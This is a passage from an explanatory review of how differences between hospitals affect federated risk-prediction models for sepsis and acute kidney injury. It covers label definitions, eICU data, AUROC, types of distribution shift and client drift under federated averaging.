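# Data distribution drift across hospitals in federated risk prediction for sepsis and acute kidney injury

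## Sepsis, acute kidney injury and training a model across hospitals

Federated learning trains one statistical model on the records of several hospitals without moving the records. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends only the resulting numbers to a central server, which combines them. Researchers have tried this on two dangerous complications of intensive care, sepsis and acute kidney injury (AKI), where the model estimates how likely a patient is to develop the complication in the coming hours. But hospitals admit different people, give different drugs and keep records differently, so a model trained across all of them may work poorly at some of them. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *An adaptive federated learning framework for clinical risk prediction*, call this problem data distribution drift, which covers any difference between hospitals in the data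 a model learns from, whether in patients, treatments, measurements, labels or the links among them.

### The two conditions, and how researchers find them in records

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection injures its own organs. The current definition, Sepsis-3, comes from a task force of 19 specialists. Their paper, *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016), describes sepsis as "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection". No laboratory test can establish whether a patient has sepsis, and cultures, which try to grow a microbe from blood or other fluids, are positive in only 30% to 40% of cases. Researchers therefore need a rule they can apply to patients' records.

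The Sepsis-3 rule requires suspected infection and a rise of at least 2 points in the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score. SOFA gives 0 to 4 points to each of six systems (lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys). For example, a platelet count below 150 thousand per microlitre scores 1 point, and one below 100 thousand scores 2. The starting score counts as zero unless the patient is already known to have organ problems. Among hospital patients with suspected infection, about 10% of those who scored 2 or more died. Doctors who suspect an infection usually order a culture and start antibiotics, so the two orders together are used as the sign of suspected infection. The antibiotic must follow within 72 hours if the culture came first, and the culture must follow within 24 hours if the antibiotic came first.

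Studies apply the Sepsis-3 definition differently. Singer and colleagues look for organ failure from 48 hours before the suspected infection to 24 hours after it, whereas Pan and colleagues look from 24 hours before to 12 hours after. A patient whose organs begin to fail 18 hours after the suspected infection therefore meets the first criterion but not the second. Pan and colleagues also had few culture results, so they identified infection from the diagnoses that staff had documented, which makes the label depend partly on how each hospital keeps its records. *Descriptors of Sepsis Using the Sepsis-3 Criteria*, a British study, scored an organ as healthy when its data were missing and did not count planned-surgery patients who arrived in intensive care already on antibiotics, on the assumption that the drugs were preventive.

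AKI is a sudden loss of kidney function over hours or days. Its usual marker is creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. The standard criteria come from the 2012 guideline of Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes (KDIGO), a nonprofit foundation. A patient has AKI if any one of these holds:

- creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours;
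- creatinine reaches at least 1.5 times its baseline, and the rise is known or presumed to have happened within the past 7 days;
- urine output stays below 0.5 mL per kilogram of body weight per hour for 6 hours.

For someone weighing 80 kg, the urine threshold is 40 mL an hour. The two labels can overlap. If an infected patient's creatinine rises from 1.0 to 2.0 mg/dL in a day, that rise alone meets the AKI criteria and adds 2 points to the SOFA score.

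The criteria for both sepsis and AKI are being revised. SOFA-2, a revised organ score published in October 2025, changes the scoring of all six organ systems, with the largest changes for the lungs and kidneys. *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* warns that it may substantially alter which patients count as septic. Germany's 2025 *S3 guideline on sepsis* keeps the Sepsis-3 definition and the 2-point rise. For AKI, KDIGO (2026) circulated a draft definition based on abnormalities of kidney "function or structure", so markers of tissue damage could count alongside creatinine and urine output. The federated studies described below use the older criteria.

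A few hours' notice could let doctors give fluids and antimicrobial drugs sooner for sepsis. For acute kidney injury, they could stop drugs that harm the kidney and measure creatinine and urine more often. These benefits are plausible but not certain, since Singer and colleagues say only that prompt management "may improve outcomes". A warning from a model also helps only if staff have not already noticed the problem.

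### What the model receives and what it predicts

Researchers turn a hospital stay into a prediction task by dividing it into an observation window and a prediction window. The model uses data from the first to predict whether the condition will appear in the second.

For AKI, the model receives the first 24 hours of data after admission to intensive care and predicts whether AKI will appear in the next 24. For a patient admitted at 8 a.m. on Monday, it uses data up to 8 a.m. on Tuesday to predict whether AKI will appear by 8 a.m. on Wednesday. Pan and colleagues reduce the data from the observation window to 358 features, each a recorded fact about the patient. Most of the laboratory tests and vital signs supply four features each (earliest, latest, highest and lowest value), 237 features record whether the patient received a given medication, and eight cover demographic and similar facts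 such as age and body mass index.

The task is to predict AKI within a one-day window. More than half of intensive care patients develop AKI at some point, according to *Practical approach to detection and management of acute kidney injury*, but only about 5% to 10% counted as positive at the seven hospitals that Pan and colleagues studied, at least partly because the window is short.

Sepsis has no fixed onset time, and the standard task is to predict whether it will begin in the next 6 hours. For each septic patient, Pan and colleagues find when the patient first met the sepsis criteria and give the model all data from admission until 6 hours before that time. Each patient who never became septic gets a random index time, drawn from the septic patients' onset times, and the data again stop 6 hours earlier. Without these index times, the patients without sepsis could have much longer observation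 windows, and the model could learn to tell the groups apart by the length of the record.

Rajendran, Xu and colleagues (2023) set similar tasks in *Data heterogeneity in federated learning with Electronic Health Records*, with a second version of the AKI task that uses 48 hours of data. For patients without sepsis, they took a random stretch of the stay, usually 24 or 48 hours long. Each patient enters the sepsis test once, at a time the researchers chose knowing the outcome. Clinicians don't know the onset time in advance, so a working alarm would have to run repeatedly through the stay. Testing one snapshot per patient doesn't measure how often such an alarm would go off falsely.

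### Training without moving the records

A single hospital often has too few cases, and too narrow a range of patients, to train a model that works elsewhere. Pooling records from many hospitals could remedy this, but hospitals mostly avoid it because the records are sensitive and privacy law restricts their exchange. Removing names helps only up to a point. *Federated Learning in Multi-Center Critical Care Research* (Mehrjou, Soleymani and colleagues, 2022) gives images of faces as an example of data for which anonymisation is limited.

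The basic federated method is federated averaging, or FedAvg. It relies on the fact that a trained model is a list of numbers, its parameters. In the simplest kind of model there is roughly one per feature, a weight that sets how much a high creatinine, say, raises the predicted risk. One round goes like this:

1. The server sends the current parameters to the hospitals. Before the first round these are random numbers.
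2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients, adjusting the parameters step by step so that the predicted risks fit the recorded outcomes better. Rajendran and colleagues had each hospital make one pass through its data per round; other set-ups allow many.
3. Each hospital sends its adjusted parameters back. No patient's record leaves the building.
4. The server averages the parameters and the next round begins from the result.

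The averaging step usually gives larger hospitals more say:

w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ

Here wₖ is the set of parameters from hospital k, nₖ is its number of patients, n is the total number of patients across participating hospitals, and w is the new set of shared parameters. Suppose three hospitals have 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 patients, and their local training produces creatinine weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The new shared weight is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.59, compared with 0.50 for an unweighted average.

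Published descriptions are somewhat loose about how hospitals' models are weighted when they are averaged. Rajendran and colleagues describe weighting by size in their text but give a plain average as their equation, and the pseudocode of Mehrjou and colleagues also uses a plain average. The choice hardly matters when hospitals are similar in size. But Mehrjou and colleagues ran some experiments that mixed hospitals with as few as 5 patients and as many as 5,000, and a plain average gives the smallest of these the same weight as the largest. Weighting by size makes the shared model favour the large hospitals. With either rule, averaging several good local models may not produce a good model for any hospital.

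Studies in this field compare federated training with a few alternatives. A *local model* is trained on one hospital's data alone. A *pooled model* is trained on all the hospitals' data, gathered in one place. A *federated model* is also a single model for all the hospitals, but they train it without moving records. A *personalised model* has some parameters that all the hospitals share and others that are fitted to one hospital. Pan and colleagues' method produces such models.

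Researchers can test a pooled model even when hospitals cannot pool their records, because they use a public database and simulate the separation between hospitals. Rajendran and colleagues trained all their models, including the federated ones, on one Apple computer. This is fine for comparing methods, but it leaves out most of the practical work of getting hospitals to run the same software on compatible records.

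### How to tell whether a model is any good

The usual score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who does not, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* cites AUROCs of 0.79 for the new organ score and 0.77 for the old one in predicting death, and treats this as a slight improvement.

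Researchers can summarize a model's AUROC across several hospitals in two ways. The macro AUROC is the average of the hospitals' separate AUROCs. The micro AUROC is a single figure computed from all the hospitals' predictions pooled together. The two can differ a lot. Suppose hospital A has one patient who becomes septic, with a predicted risk of 0.8, and two who do not, at 0.5 and 0.4. At hospital B, the septic patient is at 0.3 and the others are at 0.2 and 0.1. The model ranks patients perfectly within each hospital, so the macro AUROC is 1. When the six patients are pooled, B's septic patient ranks below both of A's non-septic patients. The model then correctly ranks 6 of the 8 pairs of septic and non-septic patients, which gives a micro AUROC of 0.75.

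Micro AUROC can also be higher than macro AUROC, which is easier to miss. Suppose two hospitals have 1,000 patients each, 20% become septic at one and 1% at the other, and a model gives every patient their own hospital's rate as a risk score. Patients in the same hospital all get the same score, so the macro AUROC is 0.5. The micro AUROC is about 0.75, and it exceeds 0.5 only because the scores differ between hospitals. The macro figure is more relevant for a doctor choosing which patients to watch on one ward.

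AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it does not measure calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. Among patients given a 20% risk, for example, about 20 in 100 should develop the condition. The lazy model is perfectly calibrated at both hospitals but useless for ranking patients within either. Halving all of a well-calibrated model's predictions would leave its AUROC unchanged, but every predicted risk would be half what it should be, and staff who act only above a fixed threshold would miss patients. Pan and colleagues report macro and micro AUROC but not calibration.

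### The database behind most of the studies

Most of this research uses the eICU Collaborative Research Database, which grew out of a Philips telemedicine programme in which staff monitor intensive care patients remotely. It holds 200,859 stays by 139,367 patients at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Because it is public and records the hospital for each stay, researchers can check one another's work and treat the hospitals as separate participants.

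It is also getting old, with its newest records dating from about eleven years ago. All of its records predate the publication of Sepsis-3 in February 2016, so researchers have applied that definition to patients whose doctors were working without it. Mehrjou and colleagues point out that it leaves out hospitals without digital records, and they expect much larger differences in a federation that spans several countries. Pan and colleagues kept only the seven hospitals with the most patients and usable records. Rajendran and colleagues also used seven hospitals, each with at least 500 beds. Both studies therefore exclude small hospitals, which have the most to gain from other hospitals' data.

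### Three meanings of "drift"

Pan and colleagues use "distribution drift" to mean differences between hospitals over the same period. In much of machine learning, "drift" instead means change over time, as when a model trained on patients from 2015 is used on patients in 2026, after the introduction of new drugs, new equipment and perhaps a new organ failure score. Drift over time can badly degrade a model even at a single hospital, without any federated training.

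Client drift happens during federated training. Between rounds of averaging, each client (here, a hospital) trains its own copy of the model, which moves towards the solution that best fits its own patients. The longer the hospitals train alone, the further apart their copies can move. Client drift is easy to confuse with differences in the hospitals' data because those differences are a main cause of it, and Mehrjou and colleagues use "client shift" for both. Changes to the training procedure, such as averaging more often, can partly remedy client drift, but averaging more often doesn't help when a drug signals high risk at one hospital and routine care at another.

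## What hospital records show about the differences

Hospitals differ in the patients they admit, in how staff treat them and in what staff write down. These differences are hard to separate in the records, because an illness appears there only when somebody measures, treats or documents it. The most detailed counts come from the seven large eICU hospitals that Rajendran and colleagues studied. Pan and colleagues seem to have used several of the same hospitals, since four have identical patient totals in the two studies' AKI cohorts. The two papers are therefore not independent evidence.

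### Patients

Patients at Rajendran's seven hospitals look similar in age, sex and weight. Women make up 41% to 47% of the AKI cohort, depending on the hospital, and 54% to 59% of patients are between 50 and 75. Race varies far more, with Black patients making up 2% of the AKI cohort at one north-eastern hospital and 30% at one in the South (1% and 32% in the sepsis cohort). Four hospitals list no Hispanic patients among more than 2,300 people each, which probably has more to do with how staff fill in the ethnicity field than with whom the hospitals treated.

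Age also differs when the selection changes. In Pan's AKI cohort, 39% of patients are 60 or older at one hospital, which does not match any of Rajendran's, compared with 57% to 62% at the other six.

Patients also arrive by different routes. The share who had elective surgery ranges from 12% to 28% across hospitals. At one hospital, half the patients come from the emergency department and 1% by direct admission, while at another the figures are 23% and 26%.

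The hospitals also differ in which units treat their patients. Mixed medical-surgical units take 88% of patients at one hospital and 16% at another, and three hospitals have almost no patients in such units. Cardiac intensive care units take half the patients at one hospital, while three others have no unit of that name. Some of this difference is only in naming, since two of those three have a combined coronary and cardiothoracic unit that would take many of the same patients.

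### Care

The type of unit matters because it affects treatment. Rajendran and colleagues give the example of two patients with AKI who may receive nearly opposite treatments. One has heart failure and is in a cardiac unit, where doctors may give furosemide, a drug that makes the body shed fluid. The other has septic shock and is in a medical unit, where doctors may give large amounts of fluid.

The seven hospitals differ most visibly in medication. Of 254 drugs in the data, only 22 appear at all seven, and about 20 appear at just one. Even when several hospitals use a drug, the share of patients who receive it varies widely. The researchers attribute this to doctors' preferences, local protocols and hospital pharmacies' purchasing decisions. Some of these differences have no medical meaning. For example, lispro and aspart are two fast-acting insulins with much the same use, and a pharmacy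 may stock only one.

Some of the variation may still come from differences in recording. In *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*, Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018) found that 16% of the 208 hospitals had no medication orders on file for any patient, and 27% had no records of continuous drug infusions. The medication table also lists orders, which staff usually but not always carry out. Pan and colleagues chose hospitals with usable records, which should remove the worst cases. But their medication features are yes-or-no entries, so a "no" can mean either that nobody gave the drug or that nobody recorded it.

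### Laboratory tests and vital signs

Laboratory tests and vital signs seem to vary less between hospitals. Rajendran and colleagues found that these features tended to be important in the models at most hospitals, while those important at only a few were mostly medications and demographics. This is evidence about which features the models used, and only indirectly about how much the measurements themselves vary.

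We would expect laboratory results and vital signs to vary less between hospitals than medication records. A creatinine of 2.0 mg/dL means roughly the same thing anywhere, while a prescription depends on a clinician's choice. Almost every intensive care patient has blood tests, and bedside monitors store vital signs automatically. The database's makers also matched each hospital's test names to a standard list of 158. More than 80% of patients have laboratory data at 96% of the hospitals, while more than 80% have medication orders at 72% of the hospitals.

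Smaller differences can still be substantial, especially across countries. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, compared 48 measurements, nearly all of them laboratory tests and vital signs, in three databases: eICU, MIMIC-IV (one hospital in Boston) and HiRID (one hospital in Switzerland). They calculated each measurement's mean, variance, minimum and maximum for each stay. Between 18 and 29 of the 48 measurements differed significantly on all four statistics, depending on the pair of databases.

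With tens of thousands of stays, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. The researchers therefore also calculated Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and counted 0.5 or more as at least a medium difference. The two American databases, eICU and MIMIC-IV, had the largest number of statistically significant differences between them (29) but the fewest of medium size or larger (7). The Swiss hospital had 16 differences of at least medium size from eICU and 18 from MIMIC-IV.

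Some of these gaps seem to come from reporting conventions. Values for band neutrophils, a type of immature white blood cell, ran from 0 to 100% in one database and from 0 to 10% in the others. Tranchellini and colleagues suspect that laboratories report the test differently, but they did not trace the causes. Urine output also had a different distribution in each database, which matters because it is part of the definition of AKI.

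### Sepsis labels

The outcome that a model learns to predict differs between hospitals too. These are the rates in Pan's cohort:

| Hospital | AKI | Sepsis | Septic patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 1.5% | 89 of 5,919 |
| 2 | 5.6% | 4.5% | 135 of 2,996 |
| 3 | 9.6% | 5.8% | 187 of 3,212 |
| 4 | 4.8% | 4.5% | 123 of 2,748 |
| 5 | 5.9% | 0.6% | 21 of 3,578 |
| 6 | 7.6% | 20.2% | 459 of 2,276 |
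| 7 | 8.5% | 0.4% | 13 of 3,344 |

The paper reports 0.1% for sepsis at hospital 5, but 21 of 3,578 is 0.6%. Black patients make up 7% of hospital 4's AKI cohort and 29% of its sepsis cohort, a gap far too large for one hospital over the same two years. Hospital 4's row probably contains data from two different hospitals, because its sepsis figures match one of Rajendran's hospitals and its AKI figures match none.

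The highest AKI rate at any hospital is twice the lowest, while the highest sepsis rate is about fifty times the lowest. Hospital 6 has 9% of the patients in the sepsis cohort but 45% of those with sepsis.

Some of the difference in sepsis rates could be due to differences in illness. Hospital 7 has the youngest patients, and hospital 1 has many elective surgery patients, who may be less prone to infection. But elective patients explain little of the gap between hospitals 1 and 6. These hospitals match two of Rajendran's, so the number of elective patients at each is known. Even if none of those patients became septic, the sepsis rate among the remaining patients would be 2.1% at hospital 1 and 24.1% at hospital 6, and the ratio between the hospitals' rates would fall only from about 13 to about 12.

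Differences in recording more likely explain much of the range, particularly at the low end. Staff enter microbiology results into eICU by hand, and 89% of hospitals entered none, so Pan and colleagues relied on documented diagnoses. About three-quarters of hospitals documented diagnoses for more than 80% of their patients, but about one in eight did so for fewer than 60%. A hospital that seldom records diagnoses will appear to have little sepsis. Creatinine results reach the database from the laboratory without manual entry, which may be why AKI rates differ much less.

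A second study of eICU, *Generalisability of deep learning-based early warning in the intensive care unit* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023), found a similar pattern. The researchers treated antibiotics alone as the sign of suspected infection in eICU. Even so, 80 of the 208 hospitals had no sepsis cases, whereas only two had no AKI. Some of the 80 may be small, but it seems very unlikely that over a third of the hospitals went two years without a patient becoming septic in intensive care. The researchers excluded all 80 for insufficient recording, but this does not remove hospitals that record only some of their cases.

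The database's makers removed the free-text notes and the link back to the original charts, so a doctor cannot reread the records from hospitals 6 and 7 to judge who really had sepsis.

### The same rules in four databases

Converting data to common definitions and units can reduce the effect of differences in how hospitals record it. Rockenschaub and colleagues used software to do this for eICU, MIMIC-IV, HiRID and the Amsterdam database AUMCdb.

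| | AUMCdb | HiRID | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical admissions | 72% | not recorded | 19% | 34% |
| Median stay in intensive care | 24 hours | 24 hours | 42 hours | 48 hours |
| AKI | 18.6% | 23.2% | 37.9% | 41.7% |
| Sepsis | 4.2% | 6.6% | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| Deaths in intensive care | 15.8% | 8.2% | 5.5% | 7.3% |

The sepsis rates are now close together, though each eICU figure is an average over many hospitals, whose rates may vary widely. AKI rates still differ more than twofold. The European patients stayed about half as long, so AKI had less time to appear. Amsterdam has the lowest rates of both conditions but the highest death rate, so the European patients were not obviously healthier. That death rate covers only patients who stayed at least 30 hours, which excludes many routine surgical cases.

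Even these rules were not quite uniform. Rockenschaub and colleagues required both an antibiotic and a culture in Amsterdam and Boston, but only an antibiotic in eICU and HiRID, where culture data were missing or unreliable. They also required at least three days of antibiotics, to exclude preventive courses. An earlier study by Moor and colleagues had found sepsis rates as high as 37% in HiRID, more than five times the 6.6% that Rockenschaub and colleagues found. Rockenschaub and colleagues suspect that the three-day rule explains the difference.

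The three-day rule also makes the sepsis label depend on prescribing habits. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* describes a Berlin dataset in which 10.3% of stays counted as septic, compared with 5.6% in MIMIC-IV. Patients received antibiotics for at least three days in 5,351 of the Berlin stays, and 4,134 of those (77%) were labeled septic. A hospital whose doctors stop antibiotics after two days when cultures come back negative would report less sepsis, even if its patients were identical to another hospital's.

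*Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* reports sepsis in 31.8% of stays in MIMIC-III, an older database from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV. That is about six times the MIMIC-IV rate. The two databases do not cover identical years, but different rules for identifying sepsis probably account for most of the gap. The same paper reports a rate of 14.2% at a hospital in Utrecht, although patients there were more likely to die or need a ventilator. So a higher sepsis rate does not show that a hospital has sicker patients.

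Labels may not be comparable even when studies name the same definition of sepsis. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* reviewed 34 studies, 32 of which used Sepsis-3, and found reported sepsis rates from 0.15% to 50%.

### Why eICU has both 38% and 5% to 10% AKI

Rockenschaub and colleagues found AKI in 38% of eICU stays, while Pan and colleagues found it in 5% to 10% of patients at their seven eICU hospitals. The rates differ mainly because Rockenschaub's team counted any AKI that began between six hours and seven days after admission to intensive care, and Pan's team counted only AKI diagnosed in the second 24 hours. Half of all eICU stays also last less than 42 hours, so many patients leave before that period ends.

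Moving the window changes the labels even when its length stays the same. Rajendran's second AKI task covers the third day instead of the second. At the four hospitals with matching patient totals, it has 34% to 56% more positive patients than Pan's task. The largest hospital has 476 positive patients in Rajendran's task and 306 in Pan's.

The inclusion rules also differ, but in ways that should have narrowed the gap between the two figures. Pan and colleagues kept patients with end-stage kidney disease or on dialysis, whose creatinine can easily change by 0.3 mg/dL between sessions. Rockenschaub and colleagues excluded patients whose baseline creatinine was above 4 mg/dL, as well as anyone who developed AKI in the first six hours. The two teams also studied different sets of hospitals, which may account for some of the remaining difference.

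### What a missing value carries

Doctors order tests for a reason, so a missing result is informative. Suppose hospital A orders lactate, a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis, only for the 200 patients in every 1,000 who worry the staff. Sixty of those become septic, as do 10 of the other 800. Whatever the test shows, patients with a lactate result have a 30% risk of sepsis on average, compared with about 1% for those without one. Hospital B also has 70 septic patients per 1,000 but tests everyone on arrival, so the existence of a result there doesn't help predict sepsis.

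A model can learn a hospital's testing patterns from which values are missing. Rockenschaub et al. and Tranchellini et al. both filled in missing values and marked each one, so the model could distinguish them from real results. Rockenschaub et al. warn that a model may learn to detect the tests that a local sepsis protocol prescribes instead of the biology of sepsis. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* notes that the timing and type of test orders vary between clinicians and regions, and that differences in measurement can especially damage calibration.

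Rajendran and colleagues estimated missing values from each patient's other measurements. The estimates still partly reflect each hospital's testing habits, since hospital A would be estimating lactate for 800 patients who caused no concern from the 200 who did. Wang, Wentzlof and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules*, compared septic patients in eICU and MIMIC-III and instead discarded any variable that was more than 60% missing. This removed the blood acidity and oxygen measurements, which they thought might have been useful.

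Missing urine records can change the AKI label. If staff chart no urine, only creatinine can show AKI, so they miss some cases. Irregular charting can also create false cases. Rockenschaub and colleagues divided each recorded volume by the hours since the previous record. An 80 kg patient who steadily produces 60 mL an hour is well above the AKI threshold of 40. But if staff record 360 mL at hour 6, miss the next 360 mL, and record another 360 mL at hour 18, the calculation gives 360 / 12 = 30 mL an hour for 12 hours, and the patient wrongly meets the criteria for AKI. In eICU, about three-quarters of hospitals have fluid records for more than 80% of their patients, and 2% have none.

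### Which differences matter to a model

These counts alone don't show which differences would make a model's predictions worse. Rajendran and colleagues suggest that medications and types of unit are important causes, but they did not equalise either one to see whether the models improved. A large difference can be harmless if patients with the same test results face the same risk everywhere. A model may then work equally well at a hospital where 12% of patients had elective surgery and one where 28% did.

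Differences are harder to spot when two hospitals use a drug equally often but for different reasons. Suppose each gives furosemide to 30% of its patients, one mostly for heart failure and the other mostly when the kidneys are already failing. Receiving the drug would then indicate a different risk of AKI at each hospital, but a table of medication use would show 30% for both.

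## Why the differences unsettle a shared model: theory and simulation

Differences between hospitals can damage a shared model in two ways. If patients with the same recorded features face different risks at different hospitals, no single model is right for every hospital, even one trained on pooled records. Federated training can also miss the best single model, because the hospitals train their copies separately before averaging them. The two problems often occur together, but a remedy for one may not help with the other.

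### Types of shift

Write x for a patient's recorded features and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the patient develops the condition. The data at hospital k follow a distribution Pₖ(x, y), which factors in two ways:

Pₖ(x, y) = Pₖ(y | x) Pₖ(x) = Pₖ(x | y) Pₖ(y)

Pₖ(x) is the hospital's mix of patients and Pₖ(y) is how common the condition is there. Pₖ(y | x) is the risk for a patient with features x, which is what a prediction model estimates. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) classifies differences between participants by which of these varies.

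**Covariate shift** means that Pₖ(x) differs between hospitals while P(y | x) is the same. Suppose that at two hospitals, 20% of patients with high creatinine on the first day develop AKI on the second day, compared with 4% of other patients. If 30% of patients at hospital A and 10% at hospital B have high creatinine, the AKI rates are 8.8% and 5.6%, but one model can give the correct risks at both. Its AUROC is still 0.71 at A and 0.64 at B, because a smaller share of B's AKI cases had high creatinine. A lower AUROC at a second hospital therefore doesn't prove that the features relate to AKI differently there.

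**Shift in prevalence** means that Pₖ(y) differs between hospitals while P(x | y) is the same. Suppose that 60% of septic patients and 15% of other patients have raised lactate at every hospital. In Pan's cohort, the sepsis rate is 1.5% at hospital 1 and 20.2% at hospital 6. By Bayes' rule, a patient with raised lactate would have a 6% risk of sepsis at hospital 1 and a 50% risk at hospital 6.

So a shift in prevalence changes the risk for given features too, but it moves every patient's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a risk p, by the same amount, here 2.8. Adding one constant per hospital corrects the predictions and keeps the order of patients within each hospital the same.

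**Conditional shift** means that Pₖ(y | x) differs between hospitals, often in ways that a single constant cannot correct. In the earlier furosemide example, suppose the risk of AKI is 10% for patients treated for heart failure and 40% for those whose kidneys are already failing. If 80% of furosemide patients at hospital A and 20% at hospital B have heart failure, patients who receive the drug have a 16% risk at A and a 34% risk at B. A model that also includes the reason for the prescription avoids this problem because the risk for each reason is the same at both hospitals. Recording more about patients can therefore turn conditional shift into covariate shift.

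Differences in labeling can also cause conditional shift. If staff at one hospital document only a quarter of sepsis cases, a patient with a true risk of 20% has a 5% chance of receiving the label there. A model fitted to that hospital's records would understate patients' true risk.

Real data probably mix all of these shifts. The survey suggests that one shared model may be enough under covariate shift, but that conditional shift may require some personalisation.

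### When no single model is right

A logistic model adds up each feature's contribution to the log-odds and converts the total into a risk. Suppose the baseline log-odds are −2 at both hospitals, a risk of 12%. A drug adds 1 at hospital A and subtracts 1 at hospital B, so patients on the drug have a true risk of 27% at A and 5% at B. Averaging the two drug coefficients gives zero, so the averaged model predicts 12% for these patients at both hospitals.

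Pooling the records doesn't solve this. If the hospitals treat equal numbers of patients with the drug, about 16% of all treated patients develop the condition, and the pooled model predicts that risk for each of them. (Averaging log-odds instead of risks would give 12%.) The prediction is far too low at A and more than three times the true risk at B. The pooled model also ranks treated patients above untreated ones, which is the wrong order at B. If half the patients at each hospital receive the drug, the model's AUROC is 0.62 at A and 0.38 at B, where it is worse than chance. Adding more patients would make the 16% estimate more precise but would not correct these errors.

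Sattler, Müller and Samek (2019), in *Clustered Federated Learning*, state the assumption that fails here. Ordinary federated learning assumes that some set of parameters w* minimises the expected loss Rₖ (a measure of prediction error) at every hospital at once, at least among nearby alternatives:

Rₖ(w*) ≤ Rₖ(w) for every hospital k and every w near w*

A shared model cannot suit every hospital if their conditional distributions disagree, or if the model is too simple to fit them all. An overly simple model can fail under covariate shift alone. For example, both low and high body temperature can be signs of sepsis, but a model with a single temperature coefficient can only make risk rise or fall steadily with temperature. A hospital whose patients mostly have normal or low temperatures would fit a negative coefficient, and one whose patients mostly have normal or high temperatures would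 fit a positive one, even if the risk at each temperature were the same at both hospitals. A more flexible model could suit both. *Federated Learning under Covariate Shifts with Generalization Guarantees* develops another approach, which weights training examples to correct for the difference in patient mix.

When the assumption fails, the server can detect it from the hospitals' gradients (the slopes of their losses), without seeing any records. At the best joint solution, these gradients cancel out in total but are not zero individually. In the drug example, further training on A's patients would raise the drug's coefficient, and further training on B's would lower it. Sattler and colleagues use such opposing gradients to group participants.

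### Client drift

Client drift is a separate problem, which pooling the records would avoid. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its loss is w²/2 at hospital A and 9(w − 1)²/2 at hospital B. Training alone, A would reach w = 0 and B would reach w = 1. The joint loss is lowest where the two slopes cancel, so w + 9(w − 1) = 0 and w = 0.9. This is closer to B's minimum because B's loss rises more steeply around it, as it might if many more of B's patients received the drug whose effect w represents.

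Now suppose each hospital trains its copy to convergence and the server averages the results. The copies arrive at 0 and 1, and the average is 0.5. The joint loss there is 1.25, compared with a minimum of 0.45. Further rounds don't help, because each hospital's copy returns to its own optimum.

Averaging after every step avoids the error. In each step, a hospital moves w downhill by the slope times a step size, here 0.1. Starting from 0.9, the slopes are 0.9 at A and −0.9 at B, so the copies move to 0.81 and 0.99. Their average is still 0.9. If the hospitals take a second step before averaging, the slopes are now 0.81 and −0.09, and the copies move to 0.729 and 0.999. B's copy has almost stopped while A's is still moving, and the average falls to 0.864. Over many rounds, the shared model settles further from 0.9 the more local steps there are:

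| Local steps per round | Where the shared w settles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.61 |
| To the end | 0.50 |

Pathak and Wainwright (2020), in *FedSplit*, proved the general result for convex losses, the bowl-shaped kind used here. If training with one local step per round settles, it settles at the joint optimum. With more local steps per round, it generally settles somewhere else, even if each hospital uses all its patients in every step.

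*Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging's Bias and Federated Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation* (Mangold, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) shows that for small steps the error is roughly proportional to γ(H − 1), where γ is the step size and H is the number of local steps. Smaller steps therefore reduce the error, though training needs more rounds. With ten local steps per round, cutting the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 changes the result from 0.61 to 0.86. The main part of the error also disappears if the hospitals' losses curve equally at the joint optimum. If A's and B's losses curved equally, the joint optimum would be 0.5 and simple averaging would find it.

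Client drift can occur without conditional shift. Pathak and Wainwright simulated 25 sites with 500 records each and the same true relationship at every site. The local optima differed only by chance, but averaging after 10 or 100 local steps still did not reach the joint optimum. This error may be too small to matter in practice, since all 25 local optima should lie near the same true values. Even under covariate shift, the local optima would coincide and the error would vanish if the sites had unlimited data and a suitable model. Pathak and Wainwright consider a shared optimum unrealistic, and point out that sites with one would gain little from training together.

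Larger differences can make extra local training counterproductive. In *SCAFFOLD*, Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) divided images of handwritten characters among 100 simulated participants and counted the rounds FedAvg needed to reach 50% accuracy. When they sorted the images by character, so that participants held different ones, FedAvg needed 258 rounds with one local pass through the data per round, 711 with ten passes, and more than 1,000 with twenty. When they shuffled the images evenly, it needed 83 rounds with one pass, 6 with ten, and 4 with twenty. Sorting by label is an extreme case, though, because hospitals all see patients with and without the condition.

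In the eICU data, Mehrjou and colleagues found that more local passes generally improved a federated model that predicted survival in intensive care. They took this as a sign that the hospitals' distributions were not too different. But they tested the model on patients from all the hospitals together, so the overall score could have hidden worse predictions at some hospitals.

### What FedProx and SCAFFOLD correct

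FedProx and SCAFFOLD are two modifications of FedAvg that let hospitals do more local training with less drift. FedProx, which Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, penalises each hospital's copy for moving away from the shared model. Instead of minimising its own loss Fₖ(w), the hospital minimises

Fₖ(w) + (μ/2)‖w − wᵗ‖²

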